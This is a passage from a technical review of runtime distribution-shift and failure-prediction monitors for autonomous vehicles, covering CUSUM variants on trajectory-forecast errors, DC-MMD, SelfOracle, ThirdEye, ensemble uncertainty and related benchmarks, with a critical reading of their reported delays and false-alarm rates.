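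The simulation allowed 1.5 s for the answer and planned 4 s ahead. In timing tests for a real drone, GPT-4 took an average of 18.9 s when it reasoned step by step, and a smaller GPT model took 3.1 s. Newer models are faster, but GPT-6 Astra's median time in *AutoAgent0* was 4.36 s, almost three times the 1.5 s allowed. To keep the option of stopping safely, the car in the braking example would have to start braking well before the answer arrived.

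In written scenarios for an air taxi, GPT-4 recognised 89% of the dangerous anomalies when it reasoned step by step, but only 65% when it answered at once. It wrongly chose a fallback for 10% of the harmless anomalies with step-by-step reasoning and 6% without it. The planner guarantees that the vehicle can carry out the model's choice, even if that choice is wrong.

False alarms from the fast monitor also keep the vehicle waiting longer when answers are slow. Sinha and colleagues set the monitor's threshold so that 5% of normal scenes count as unusual. At 20 independent scenes a second, a normal drive would trigger a new query about one second after the previous one ended. The vehicle would then spend about 60% of its time waiting and keeping its fallback options open if each answer took 1.5 s, and about 80% if it took 4.36 s. Real queries would come in bunches, but a vehicle that slows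 down for each one would still need a much lower false-alarm rate.

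## From 2024: change-point detection on a car's trajectory predictions

The aircraft monitors of the 1970s checked how far each measurement fell from its predicted value. A self-driving car can make a similar check. To decide whether to brake or change lanes, it forecasts where nearby vehicles will be over the next few seconds, usually with a neural network, and it can later compare each forecast with what the vehicles did. If the errors grow, the traffic may be unlike the network's training data.

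Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, apply CUSUM to these errors. They focus on shifts that a person would hardly notice. In their example, the car ahead moves slightly to one side because of debris on the road. The network wrongly predicts that it is starting a lane change, so the self-driving car brakes suddenly and risks a rear-end collision.

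The monitor reads one number per time step, the forecast error for one nearby vehicle. Guo and colleagues try three measures:

- Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the forecast and true positions.
- Final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the end of the forecast.
- Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the mean squared distance, which gives large errors more weight.

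### Full, partial and minimal knowledge

CUSUM needs the distribution of the errors before the change, f, and after it, g. In recorded traffic, a mixture of two Gaussians fits the errors better than a single one:

f(x) = w₁N(x; μ₁, σ₁²) + w₂N(x; μ₂, σ₂²),

where the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. The shifted errors follow a similar mixture. Guo and colleagues compare three detectors that know different amounts about the two mixtures:

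- CUSUM Mix knows both.
- CUSUM Sinmix knows f, but only the mean and variance of the shifted errors. It replaces g with a single Gaussian, ĝ.
- CUSUM Single knows only the mean and variance of each, and replaces both with single Gaussians.

After a shift, the CUSUM Mix statistic rises by D(g‖f) per step on average, while the CUSUM Sinmix statistic rises by D(g‖f) − D(g‖ĝ), where the second term is the loss from approximating g with ĝ. For the ADE of one predictor on city traffic, Guo and colleagues calculate average increases of 1.98 for Mix, 0.95 for Sinmix and 0.54 for Single. With the same threshold, Single would take almost four times as long as Mix to detect the shift.

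Approximating f can also break CUSUM's guarantee on false alarms, which is an MTFA of at least e^b steps for a threshold of b. Sinmix keeps the guarantee because it approximates only g, and ĝ/f has a mean of 1 on normal data whatever ĝ is. Single also approximates f, so its ratio can average more than 1 on normal data. The guarantee then no longer holds, and the designer has to set the threshold by testing.

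All three detectors need at least the mean and variance of the shifted errors, which a designer can't measure for a shift that hasn't been seen before. So Guo and colleagues add a version that assumes only a minimum shift, κ. It uses CUSUM to compare the normal error distribution, f, with the same distribution moved up by κ, adding log(f(x − κ)/f(x)) at each step.

The robustness theorem covers the worst case among all shifts of at least κ. If larger errors always add more to the sum, any bigger shift makes the sum grow faster, so the smallest shift, κ, is the hardest to detect. By Moustakides's theorem, CUSUM tuned to κ then has the shortest possible worst-case delay for its MTFA.

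The condition that a larger error always adds more evidence of a shift can fail for a mixture of two Gaussians. If both have the same standard deviation, the condition holds for every κ only when their means are at most two standard deviations apart. When the means are farther apart, an error between the two peaks can count as stronger evidence than a larger error at the upper peak, where errors are common in normal traffic.

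### Datasets and reported delays

The tests use three datasets of recorded traffic. NuScenes contains positions labelled twice a second, and the other rates come from Guo and colleagues.

| Dataset | Traffic | Steps per second | Forecast length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ApolloScape | City streets in Beijing | 2 | 6 steps (3 s) |
| NGSIM | US freeways | 10 | 25 steps (2.5 s) |
| nuScenes | Boston and Singapore | 2 | 12 steps (6 s) |

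Two neural networks make the forecasts. GRIP++ represents the vehicles and their interactions as a graph, and FQA uses an attention mechanism to weigh how much each vehicle influences the others.

The recordings contain no labelled shifts, so Guo and colleagues create them. They slightly displace one vehicle's past positions before feeding them to the network. An optimisation procedure chooses the displacement that maximises the forecast error, within limits that keep the motion physically plausible. This raises the mean ADE of GRIP++ on ApolloScape from 1.68 to 4.15 m.

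To compare delays, they set the thresholds so that all the detectors had the same MTFA and started the shift at the first step. In 10,000 trials per method with GRIP++ and ADE on ApolloScape, the average delays were as follows.

| Detector | Steps | Time at 2 steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM Mix | 3 | 1.5 s |
| CUSUM Sinmix | 5 | 2.5 s |
| CUSUM Single | 8 | 4 s |
| Z-score | 15 | 7.5 s |
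| Chi-square | 50 | 25 s |

The ranking of the three CUSUM detectors agrees with their calculated gains. The other two methods are weak competitors. The Z-score method, for example, raises an alarm when an error is far from the average of a recent window, which covered 50 steps in an earlier version of the paper. A lasting shift soon raises that average, so the longer the shift continues, the less likely the method is to detect it.

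Guo and colleagues do not report the MTFA for these delays. By the first-order law, a delay of three steps with a gain of 1.98 corresponds to an MTFA of about 380 steps, or one false alarm every three minutes.

According to the earlier version, they measured false alarms by shuffling the recorded errors 10,000 times and timing the first alarm in each shuffled sequence. Shuffling removes the dependence between the errors of overlapping forecasts, and that dependence greatly increased false alarms in Han and colleagues' tests. The ApolloScape test data contained only 2,254 errors, or 19 minutes of traffic, which is too little to show how a detector behaves over hours of driving.

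Some of the published figures conflict. The RMSE of a forecast cannot be smaller than its ADE, but the averages listed for GRIP++ on NGSIM are 1.23 m for RMSE and 4.35 m for ADE. Guo and colleagues state that the displacements raise ADE by 148.8% on average, but the six pairs of values they list give about 93%. The earlier version labels its false-alarm column as a percentage and lists 0.025 for CUSUM Mix and 0.367 for the Z-score on ApolloScape. In the discussion, 0.025 becomes 0.025%, but values like 0.367 become more than 35%. If both are fractions, CUSUM Mix had false alarms in 2.5% of the ApolloScape trials and in 24% of the trials in one nuScenes test.

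The displacements are chosen to raise the prediction error as much as possible, so an accidental displacement of the same size would usually raise it less and take longer to detect. The tests do not cover snow or an unfamiliar kind of junction, which could affect the errors in quite different ways.

### Waiting for the forecast to come true

The published delays leave out the wait before the monitor can score a forecast. Guo and colleagues label each error with the step at which the network made the forecast, and they count the delay in those steps. On ApolloScape, an alarm with a published delay of three steps (1.5 s) therefore comes at least 4.5 s after the shift, because the wait adds 3 s. The wait is 6 s on nuScenes and 2.5 s on NGSIM.

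All three waits are longer than the 1.9 s available in the braking example. In the debris example, the car would already have braked for the imagined lane change by the time the monitor could measure the error.

On a real road, some evidence of a change arrives earlier than in these tests. If another driver suddenly swerves, forecasts made just before the swerve also turn out wrong, and their errors can be measured sooner than those of later forecasts. A forecast made five steps before the swerve can be fully checked one step after it, but only one of its six positions reflects the new behaviour. In these tests, the displacements affect only the network's inputs from the change onwards, so the errors of earlier forecasts give no evidence of the change.

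A monitor could also score only the first position of each forecast, which it can check after 0.5 s on ApolloScape. But forecasts of the near future are usually accurate even in unfamiliar traffic, so each error would probably be weaker evidence of a shift. ADE averages the error over the whole forecast and FDE uses only the error at its end, so a monitor that uses either must wait until it can check the last position.

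### One false alarm an hour

The divergence indicates how long CUSUM Mix would take to detect a change at an acceptable false-alarm rate. Guo and colleagues publish two values for the same ApolloScape quantity, 0.2026 in one table and 1.01 in another. The 1.01 is for average displacement error (ADE) with the FQA predictor. With GRIP++, the value is 1.98.

The following estimates are the author's own calculation. At two steps a second, one false alarm an hour means an MTFA of 7,200 steps, whose natural logarithm is 8.9. Dividing 8.9 by the divergence gives the mean delay.

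| Divergence | Steps of evidence | Evidence | Evidence plus 3 s wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2026 | 44 | 22 s | 25 s |
| 1.01 | 9 | 4.4 s | 7.4 s |
| 1.98 | 4.5 | 2.2 s | 5.2 s |

At the lowest divergence, the monitor would take 22 s to accumulate enough evidence for an alarm, and a car travelling at 50 km/h would cover about 300 m in that time. Limiting false alarms to one in 100 hours would lengthen this part of the delay to 33 s. The law also assumes independent errors, but overlapping forecasts have dependent errors, which would probably lengthen all these delays.

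Even the shortest total is too long for an emergency, but detection at that speed could be useful when conditions stay unfamiliar for some time. A car that enters a district where people drive differently from those in its training data could slow down or hand over control within half a minute. Guo, Banerjee and Su, in a workshop paper with the same title, envisage returning control to a human driver. The driver would also need time to take over.

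### Normal traffic with two levels of error

The Gaussian mixture treats each error as an independent draw from one of two groups. Guo and Su (2025), in *Dynamic Aware*, found that errors often stay in one group, or mode, for a while. The low-error mode occurs in routine traffic that is easy to forecast. The high-error mode occurs in complicated situations, such as merges, that are still part of normal driving. A mode can last a long time on highways, but the modes alternate often at city junctions.

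A long spell in the high-error mode can cause a false alarm. Suppose errors average 1 m in the low mode, 3 m in the high mode and 4 m after a shift, each with a standard deviation of 1 m, and the low mode makes up 80% of normal traffic. A CUSUM based on the overall mixture gains about 0.32 per step while normal traffic is in the high mode. At two steps a second, it reaches 8.9, the threshold for one false alarm an hour, after about 28 steps, or 14 s.

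Guo and Su's Mode-Aware CUSUM keeps a separate sum and threshold for each mode.

1. It estimates the current mode, by default from the latest error alone.
2. It calculates log(g/f) using the normal distribution of that mode in place of the overall mixture.
3. It subtracts a penalty k and adds the result to that mode's sum, which never falls below zero.
4. It raises an alarm if the sum reaches that mode's threshold.

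The penalty and threshold depend on the recent standard deviation of the errors, σ:

d = rσ,  k = d/2,  h = (2/d²) log((1 − β)/α),

where α and β are target rates for false alarms and missed shifts, and r sets the sensitivity of each mode. The monitor moves its threshold gradually towards h. If r is 1 and both target rates are 1%, a σ of 1 gives a penalty of 0.5 and a target threshold of 9.2. If σ doubles, the penalty rises to 1 and the target falls to 2.3. Lorden's and Moustakides's proofs assume a fixed threshold, so they do not cover this detector.

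In the example above, comparing errors with the high mode alone prevents the false alarm, because the sum now loses 0.5 per step on normal high-mode errors, before the penalty. It also slows detection, because the sum gains only 0.5 per step after a real shift, compared with 1.87 for the overall mixture, so it takes about 18 steps to reach the same threshold instead of five. This delay is hard to avoid because shifted errors are large, and in this example the mode estimate assigns about 90% of them to the high mode. Mode awareness therefore helps only if it reduces false alarms enough to allow a much lower threshold.

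Guo and Su found no reliable sign of a mode change in the number of nearby vehicles, their speeds or pictures of the scene, so a car can't easily identify the mode in other ways. The mode also depends on the prediction network. On ApolloScape, the high mode accounts for 56% of errors with GRIP++ and 21% with FQA, so engineers who replace the network would have to recalibrate the monitor.

Guo and Su tested the detector on synthetic error sequences based on ApolloScape and GRIP++, with four patterns of mode switching.

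| Pattern of modes | Delay, one threshold | Delay, mode-aware | False-alarm rate, one threshold | False-alarm rate, mode-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on the previous mode | 12.5 steps | 8.2 steps | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Independent at each step | 10.9 | 7.0 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Constant | 15.3 | 9.5 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Arbitrary | 13.8 | 8.9 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

In the table, both delays and false alarms fall by about a third. The discussion instead gives reductions in delay of 87%, 80%, 10% and 77%, without explaining the difference. The false-alarm rates are also hard to interpret. Guo and Su define the rate as the reciprocal of the MTFA, so 0.12 would mean a false alarm every 8.3 steps on average. The detector would then raise an alarm about as quickly in normal traffic as after a shift, so 0.12 is more likely the share of runs with a false alarm.

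In a separate test on recorded traffic, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.11 with GRIP++ and 0.19 with FQA, at least twice that of the single-threshold CUSUM in both cases. This area is roughly the share of flagged cases that are truly OOD, averaged over thresholds, so most flagged cases were still normal.

### Comparing blocks of error pairs

In 2026, Guo and Su replaced the mode estimate with a test of the whole pattern of errors. They model normal errors as a hidden Markov process, in which the mode at each step depends on the previous mode and the monitor observes only the errors. Their detector, DC-MMD, works without a specified distribution for the shifted errors.

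It examines pairs of consecutive errors because single errors do not show how the modes alternate. Suppose low and high errors are equally common on each of two roads, but they come in long runs on the first and alternate at every step on the second. The individual errors have the same distribution on both roads, but most pairs on the first road contain two similar errors, while every pair on the second contains one low and one high error.

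1. The monitor divides the error sequence into separate blocks of m errors and forms the m − 1 pairs in each block.
2. It measures the distance D between the pairs in the block and a reference distribution of pairs from normal traffic.
3. It updates a running sum, W = max(0, W + D − ζ), and raises an alarm when W exceeds b. The constant ζ offsets the distance that normal blocks show by chance.

The distance D is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two pairs from almost 0 for very different pairs to 1 for identical ones. The square of D is the average similarity within the block, plus the average similarity within the reference data, minus twice the average similarity between the two. If the block is similar to the reference data, these terms almost cancel.

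Guo and Su adapt two bounds from earlier theory. The worst-case average delay, in steps, is at most

mb/(√d − √a)² + m√d/(√d − √a),

where d is the distance between shifted and normal pairs, minus ζ. The term a allows for random variation within a block and shrinks as blocks get longer. The mean time to false alarm is at least m·e^(qb), where q is a positive constant that depends on a and ζ. The delay therefore grows in proportion to the logarithm of the MTFA, as it does for CUSUM.

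The delay bound is too loose to guarantee a fast alarm. Guo and Su use blocks of 50 errors. With their formula for *a* and the largest distance their kernel allows, the bound's second term alone is at least 81 steps, or about 8 s at 10 steps a second and 40 s at two steps a second.

Their choice of ζ also weakens the false-alarm bound. They set it to 0.05, the average distance of normal blocks, which leaves the sum with no drift in normal traffic instead of the downward drift they intended. Doubling the threshold then only about quadruples the MTFA, whereas the bound grows exponentially with the threshold. A slightly larger ζ would restore the downward drift but lengthen the delay.

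### Testing the 2026 results

The tests again use small displacements, limited to 1 m and averaging 0.5 m, which raise the average ADE from 1.17 to 2.89 m. According to Guo and Su, DC-MMD's delays are 15 to 35% shorter than those of the best earlier sequential detector, at a similar MTFA. In one comparison with Gaussian errors, DC-MMD's delay was 17.5 steps, compared with 26.9 for Mode-Aware CUSUM and 36.2 for the 2024 mixture CUSUM. With two error distributions that produce more extreme values, DC-MMD's delay rose to 20.5 and 20.7 steps. These are increases of 17 and 18%, but the paper's discussion gives 6 and 9%.

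The delays in this comparison are for "MTFA ≈ 2", with no unit. This cannot mean two steps, because a detector that raised a false alarm every two steps would not need 17 to notice a shift. The 2 may be a logarithm, since the two versions of the 2024 method that plot the trade-off between delay and false alarms use the logarithm of the MTFA. If it is a natural logarithm, the MTFA is 7.4 steps, which is still too short. If it is a base-10 logarithm, which Guo and Su use in a revision of *Dynamic Aware*, the MTFA is 100 steps. That is possible, but it would mean a false alarm every 10 s at 10 steps a second, or every 50 s at two steps a second.

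Another comparison uses "MTFA ≈ 1", which would be 10 steps on the same scale. Every delay in that comparison is longer than 10 steps, so the detectors would raise false alarms in normal traffic sooner than they would detect a shift. The unit remains unclear because no single reading fits both comparisons.

DC-MMD as described uses separate 50-step blocks and can raise an alarm only at the end of a block. If a shift begins at the start of a block, the delay is about 50 steps at best, and if shifts begin at random moments, the average delay can't be much below 25. The reported delay of 17.5 steps therefore can't come from such blocks. Guo and Su mention sliding-window updates when they discuss computing time, and a window that moves at every step could allow an earlier alarm, but their two bounds apply to separate blocks.

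The paper gives the block length as about 5 s, which is correct for traffic recorded at 10 steps a second. At two steps a second, a block lasts 25 s, longer than a 20 s nuScenes scene. Unless the data were converted to a higher rate, a block would have to combine errors from different scenes.

The delays also can't be compared across the papers. The mixture CUSUM took three steps in the 2024 method's main test and 36 in the 2026 one. The figures are inconsistent even between versions of the 2024 method. On ApolloScape, an early version reports a delay of eight steps for CUSUM Single at a log MTFA of 4. The workshop paper reports 30 steps at a log MTFA of 3, where the delay should be shorter because false alarms are more frequent.

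In one test, the detectors were not given the shifted distribution. Over 500 runs, DC-MMD took an average of 16.7 steps to detect the shift, and a robust CUSUM tuned to a minimum shift took 16.4. A CUSUM given the wrong shifted distribution took 25.8. Most of the improvement therefore came from allowing for an unknown shift, which the robust CUSUM does equally well while storing only one running number.

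DC-MMD may still be preferable when a shift changes the order of the errors without raising their average, since the robust CUSUM responds only to larger errors. The robust version also needs a suitable κ, which Guo and Su set to 2 without giving a unit. If they mean 2 m, κ exceeds the average rise in ADE on NGSIM (1.1 m) and nuScenes (1.6 m). Only the ApolloScape displacements, at 2.3 m, are then large enough on average to meet the theorem's assumption.

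## 2020 to 2026: tests of whether alarms come before failures

Cai and Koutsoukos stopped each braking run at the first alarm, and the trajectory-error studies used recorded traffic in which no car acted on the forecasts. Neither approach could show whether an alarm would have come in time. Other researchers measured lead time directly by letting simulated cars drive until they crashed or left the road, then checking whether a monitor would have raised an alarm beforehand.

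### SelfOracle

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2019) describes SelfOracle, a monitor for networks that learn to steer by imitating a human driver.

1. An autoencoder trained on normal driving reconstructs each camera image, as in Cai and Koutsoukos's first monitor. The mean squared error over all pixels is the novelty score.
2. The monitor averages the scores of the last few frames, so that one odd frame does not set off an alarm.
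3. The designer fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the scores from normal driving. The alarm threshold is the level that this curve exceeds with a chosen probability ε.

In the published example, the fitted curve has a mean of 0.038. For an ε of 1%, the threshold is about 0.065, so an alarm requires a reconstruction error about 1.7 times the mean.

The tests used three steering networks on three tracks in the Udacity driving simulator, at up to 30 mph (48 km/h). Nine of the 72 runs had the same sunny weather as the training data. The rest had darkness, rain, snow, fog, or darkness with one of the other three, at an intensity that rose and fell over 60 s. After each crash or lane departure, the simulator put the car back on the road.

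An alarm counted as a correct prediction only if it came in a 30-frame window ending 50 frames before the failure, roughly 4 to 8 s ahead. This standard is demanding, because a car at this speed can stop in about 1.7 s on a dry road. The table shows the results for the best autoencoder and two alternatives, LSTM and DeepRoad. The LSTM network predicts each image from the preceding ones, and DeepRoad, an earlier method, compares each image with stored ones.

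| Monitor | ε | Failures predicted | Normal windows with a false alarm | Windows in changed weather with an alarm but no failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Autoencoder | 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| LSTM | 5% | 10% | 0% | 0.7% |
| DeepRoad | 5% | 33% | 5.4% | 9.7% |

The paper's introduction reports the 77% detection rate alongside a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal driving, but the results section gives the false-alarm rate as 4.6%. Each window lasts about 3 s, so 4.6% means roughly one false alarm a minute. The stricter setting reduces this to about one every 25 minutes but misses almost half of the failures.

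The widely quoted lead time of "up to 6 seconds" comes from a separate test, in which Stocco, Weiss and colleagues moved the window further from the failure. The monitor's accuracy hardly fell, even 60 frames before the failure. They were surprised and warn that the tracks may explain the result, because the weather was nearly always somewhat unusual. The monitor may therefore have recognised bad conditions rather than an approaching failure. This is consistent with the counts in changed weather, where the autoencoder flagged 405 windows that preceded a failure and 1,027 that did not.

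Computing time adds almost nothing to the delay. The conference version, *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2020), gives about 3 ms per prediction for the autoencoders and 45 ms for DeepRoad.

### Attention maps and disagreeing networks

*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) monitors the steering network's attention maps, which mark the parts of the camera image that most influence the steering. SelfOracle examines the image but not the network. The idea behind *ThirdEye* is that unusual parts of the image influence the steering when the network is likely to fail. One of the best scores measures how much the map changes over time, and the monitor uses the highest score in each time window. Using the average instead cut the share of failures predicted from 99% to 67%, because averaging a brief peak with ordinary frames hides it.

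*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) uses the steering networks' uncertainty as the score. One method is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and measure how much their steering commands differ. A variant that takes less computation, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network many times with some of its neurons randomly switched off.

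Both studies tested failures caused by defects in the steering network as well as those caused by weather. In the defect tests, networks with deliberately introduced defects, such as wrongly labelled training data, drove in sunshine. The table shows the share of all failures that each monitor predicted one, two and three seconds ahead. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct.

| Monitor | Tested in | 1 s ahead | 2 s ahead | 3 s ahead | Precision at 3 s |
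|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | *ThirdEye* | 96% | 87% | 75% | 27% |
| ThirdEye | *ThirdEye* | 100% | 99% | 98% | 44% |
| SelfOracle | Grewal and colleagues | 94% | 79% | 64% | 53% |
| ThirdEye | Grewal and colleagues | 93% | 89% | 82% | 24% |
| Dropout, 32 runs | Grewal and colleagues | 98% | 95% | 83% | 34% |
| 10 networks | Grewal and colleagues | 100% | 98% | 88% | 77% |
| 50 networks | Grewal and colleagues | 100% | 99% | 84% | 89% |

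Both papers assume three seconds is enough to avoid a failure at 30 mph. Braking alone from 100 km/h at 8 m/s² takes about 3.5 s, so even an alarm three seconds before the failure would come too late for a full stop.

ThirdEye clearly beat SelfOracle in 2022 but lost to it in 2024 on the same combined measure, even though both studies used the same simulator and much of the same data. In the 2024 study, Grewal and colleagues calculated the length of each window from the actual frame rate instead of using a fixed 15 frames. They also gave SelfOracle a stricter threshold, which would explain why it predicted fewer failures with better precision. A ranking that depends on such choices is weak evidence about which monitor would warn earlier on a road.

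The ensemble of 50 networks had a precision of 100% when predicting failures one and two seconds ahead, but the benchmarks contain only three normal runs, which were also used to set the thresholds. Grewal and colleagues also chose the best configurations and thresholds by their results on the test data. The precision figures cannot be converted into false alarms per hour, because both papers say that precision was measured in anomalous conditions but also that false alarms were counted in normal runs.

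The ensembles are fast enough for a car. An ensemble of five networks took 2.5 ms per image and one of 50 took 17.7 ms, compared with 12.8 ms for SelfOracle on the same computer. ThirdEye took about 105 times as long as the ensembles, or about a quarter of a second per image if the comparison is with five networks.

### Novelty or failure

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should look for the network's errors rather than for unfamiliar inputs, because a network handles many unfamiliar inputs correctly and gets some familiar ones wrong.

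In driving experiments, monitors flagged many inputs that the car's driving system handled without failing. The steering network in Cai and Koutsoukos's painted-line test coped with 36 of the 105 scenes that the monitor flagged. In SelfOracle's tests with changed weather, most of the flagged windows did not precede a failure. Whether those alarms were false depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. A novelty detector is right to flag snow if the training data had none, but a passenger will consider the alarm false if the car stops for snow that it could have driven through.

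The networks with deliberate defects support the second half, because they failed in familiar weather. In the 2024 tests, SelfOracle predicted 82% of these failures one second ahead but only 41% three seconds ahead. This is probably because the camera image looks ordinary until the car has drifted out of its usual position. In one example from *ThirdEye*, a defective network drove straight on at a bend, and SelfOracle's score crossed the threshold only once the car was off the road.

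Hodge and colleagues make a similar distinction between conditions that the training data did not cover and errors within the region that the model learned. For example, a developer may choose the training settings with the best overall score and end up with a network that has not learned one traffic sign. A detector that compares images with the training data is unlikely to flag that sign, because the training data includes it.

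Ten networks predicted 87% of the same failures three seconds ahead. This is weaker evidence for monitoring uncertainty than it appears, because the ensembles were healthy networks scoring images recorded while the defective ones were driving. Their disagreement reflected the view from a badly driven car, not the defective network's own uncertainty. If the ensemble had learned from wrongly labelled data, all its members might have agreed on the wrong steering angle.

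The main reply to Guérin and colleagues is that a designer needs examples of failures to train a monitor on them, and Stocco, Weiss and colleagues point out that public driving datasets contain no crashes or lane departures. The designer also doesn't know the unexpected conditions in advance, or they would have added them to the training data.

Failure labels also come late. Usually nobody can tell which single steering command was wrong, because the best angle is unknown and a small error may do no harm. It takes a chain of poor commands to cause a crash, so the label doesn't exist until the car has crashed. A novelty detector needs only data from normal driving, so it can be used from the first day.

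Simulators reduce the shortage of labelled failures. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues published 765 labelled crashes and lane departures, and *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) adds another public dataset of simulated failures. A predictor trained on these datasets may still miss kinds of failure that the simulators do not produce.

Another option is to predict the size of the steering error. Designers can measure this error on every frame of recorded human driving, so they have plenty of labels. In *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), a second network learns to predict the steering network's error, and the car alerts the driver when the predicted error exceeds five degrees. But a large steering error does not always cause a crash. An error of five degrees may be harmless on a wide, empty road and dangerous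 beside a parked lorry.

### Quick detectors and accurate detectors

Most comparisons of OOD detectors measure how well they separate shifted from normal data, not how soon they raise an alarm. A benchmark for driving systems presented in April 2026 tested nine detectors on simulated and real driving images, with three kinds of artificial weather and four kinds of adversarial attack. Detectors based on distance from the training data performed best, and reconstruction methods, the family that includes SelfOracle, were less reliable. The benchmark measured accuracy and computing time, so its results don't show which detector would raise an alarm first on a stream of images.

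*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) measures detection delay, though in a computer game, LunarLander, where a trained network lands a spacecraft. A fault begins at step 166 of 500. The nine faults include noisy sensors, delayed readings, a stuck engine control and a gradual change in how the craft responds. A detector that never raises an alarm is assigned the maximum delay of 334 steps. The table shows averages over all nine faults, and its last column gives the area under the ROC curve, calculated by comparing faulty and normal runs at the same step.

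| Detector | Mean delay (steps) | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics of a moving window | 49.2 | 0.84 |
| Distance from the normal average | 108.9 | 0.65 |
| Autoencoder | 130.3 | 0.71 |
| Disagreement between networks | 131.6 | 0.72 |
| CUSUM | 145.5 | 0.50 |
| Density estimate | 163.1 | 0.73 |
| Divergence of nearby trajectories | 261.6 | 0.54 |
| Prediction of the next state | 271.9 | 0.87 |

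The most accurate detector, which predicts the next state from the current state and the command, was also the slowest. It is suited to faults in how the craft responds to commands. When the craft suddenly began to move further at each step than it should, this detector had an area under the curve of 0.93 but took 297 steps to raise an alarm, compared with 0.90 and 27 steps for the window statistics.

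The cause is the threshold, which Mittag and colleagues set for the state predictor at the highest score seen on a separate set of normal data. Most of the other detectors used a high percentile. After a fault, many of the state predictor's scores were higher than normal for that step of the flight but still below its threshold.

A threshold at the maximum also rises as the designer collects more data, which delays the alarm. Suppose the scores are independent and Gaussian, and a shift raises them by one standard deviation. The highest of 1,000 normal scores is typically 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and a shifted score exceeds that about once in 80 observations. With 10,000 normal scores, this happens about once in 460 observations, and with a million, about once in 18,000. The false-alarm rate also depends on the amount of data instead of the designer's choice, because a new normal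 score exceeds the highest of n earlier ones with a probability of 1/(n + 1). The designer can avoid both problems by setting the threshold at a percentile that gives an acceptable false-alarm rate, and could shorten the delay further by adding up the scores over several steps.

Short delays in this benchmark can also make a detector look better than it is. Mittag and colleagues measure the delay to the first alarm after the fault begins, whatever caused that alarm, so a detector that raises alarms at random would look fast. When the fault affected the craft's response only while its main engine fired, CUSUM was the quickest detector, at 146 steps. But its area was 0.47, slightly worse than chance, so its alarms probably had little to do with the fault.

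CUSUM's poor result is consistent with the theory, which assumes that normal scores keep the same distribution. A spacecraft's height and speed change throughout a normal landing, and CUSUM's score tended to rise late in fault-free runs too. Willsky and Jones avoided this problem in aircraft by monitoring prediction errors. The closest equivalent would be to apply CUSUM to the state predictor's errors, but that combination is not among the benchmark's eight listed detectors.

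The thresholds follow different rules, so the detectors probably had different false-alarm rates, and ranking them by delay is not fair. A fairer comparison would set every detector to the same MTFA before measuring its delay.

### A learned probability of change

*STREAM-OOD* (Khalili, Bardey and Smyth, 2026) reports both detection delays and false alarms per hour on 1,440 hours of real video from cameras at 30 New York intersections. The video includes 679 labelled shifts, such as rain, a tilted camera or building work. The cameras are fixed, so their view changes far less than a car's.

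Shiryaev's rule uses a fixed value for ρ, the probability of a change at the next observation. Their monitor extends the rule with a small neural network that updates ρ at every frame. The network receives the latest novelty score, its change since the previous frame, a running average of the scores, and a signal from the part of the monitor that decides whether to update its record of normal scenes. The network learns from examples labelled with when shifts began and ended.

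The same score raises the estimated probability of a change more when ρ, the prior probability of a change, is higher. In the earlier example of Shiryaev's rule, a score of 1.5 with ρ at 0.01 raised the estimate from zero to 0.027. If the network had set ρ at 0.2 after a run of rising scores, the same score would have raised the estimate to 0.40. When the scores are steady, the network can keep ρ low so that a single odd frame has little effect.

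The monitor also keeps updating its record of normal scenes, which helps it follow ordinary changes in a street. It restricts these updates during a suspected shift because scaffolding that stood for hours would otherwise gradually count as normal, as the red wines did in Vovk and colleagues' test.

| Method | Delay (frames) | False alarms per hour | Separate alerts per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
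| Fixed probability of 0.01 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Fixed probability, tuned | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Learned probability | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Khalili and colleagues also state that CUSUM was faster than a threshold on single frames but raised more false alarms. This trade-off is usual when the designer does not set both methods to the same false-alarm rate, so the result does not show that CUSUM is worse.

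The learned probability reduced both the delay and the false-alarm rate. After training on 20 intersections, it also worked at the other ten, with a delay of 3.2 frames and 1.7 false alarms an hour. It does not beat the limit set by the first-order law, as Khalili and colleagues acknowledge, but CUSUM with a fixed model of the shift can perform much worse than that limit on real video.

The false-alarm rate is still high. At 1.6 false alarms an hour, the 739 hours of normal video would produce about 1,200, compared with 679 real shifts. The definitions also favour the monitor slightly, because an alert that starts by mistake and is still running when a shift begins counts as an immediate detection rather than a false alarm.

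For a car, the need for labelled shifts is the larger obstacle, because a car has to detect conditions that nobody has labelled, whereas a city can label hundreds of rainy days and building sites. The network receives only the novelty scores, not the images, so it might recognise the start of a new kind of shift if the scores rise in a familiar way. The test at new intersections does not settle this, because it covered the same kinds of shift in new places.

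### Alarms that trigger a fallback

SelfOracle, ThirdEye and the uncertainty monitors scored recordings, and their alarms never affected the car. Mittag and colleagues likewise scored each landing after it had ended. The SelfOracle paper leaves automatic recovery to future work, as do Grewal and colleagues.

A recording can show that an alarm came before a crash, but not whether the alarm would have prevented it. The car might have stopped in time, or it might have braked on a bend in heavy snow and skidded. Recordings also don't show the problems that unnecessary alarms would cause. A car that stopped at SelfOracle's first alarm in changed weather would have avoided many of the later failures just because it was no longer driving.

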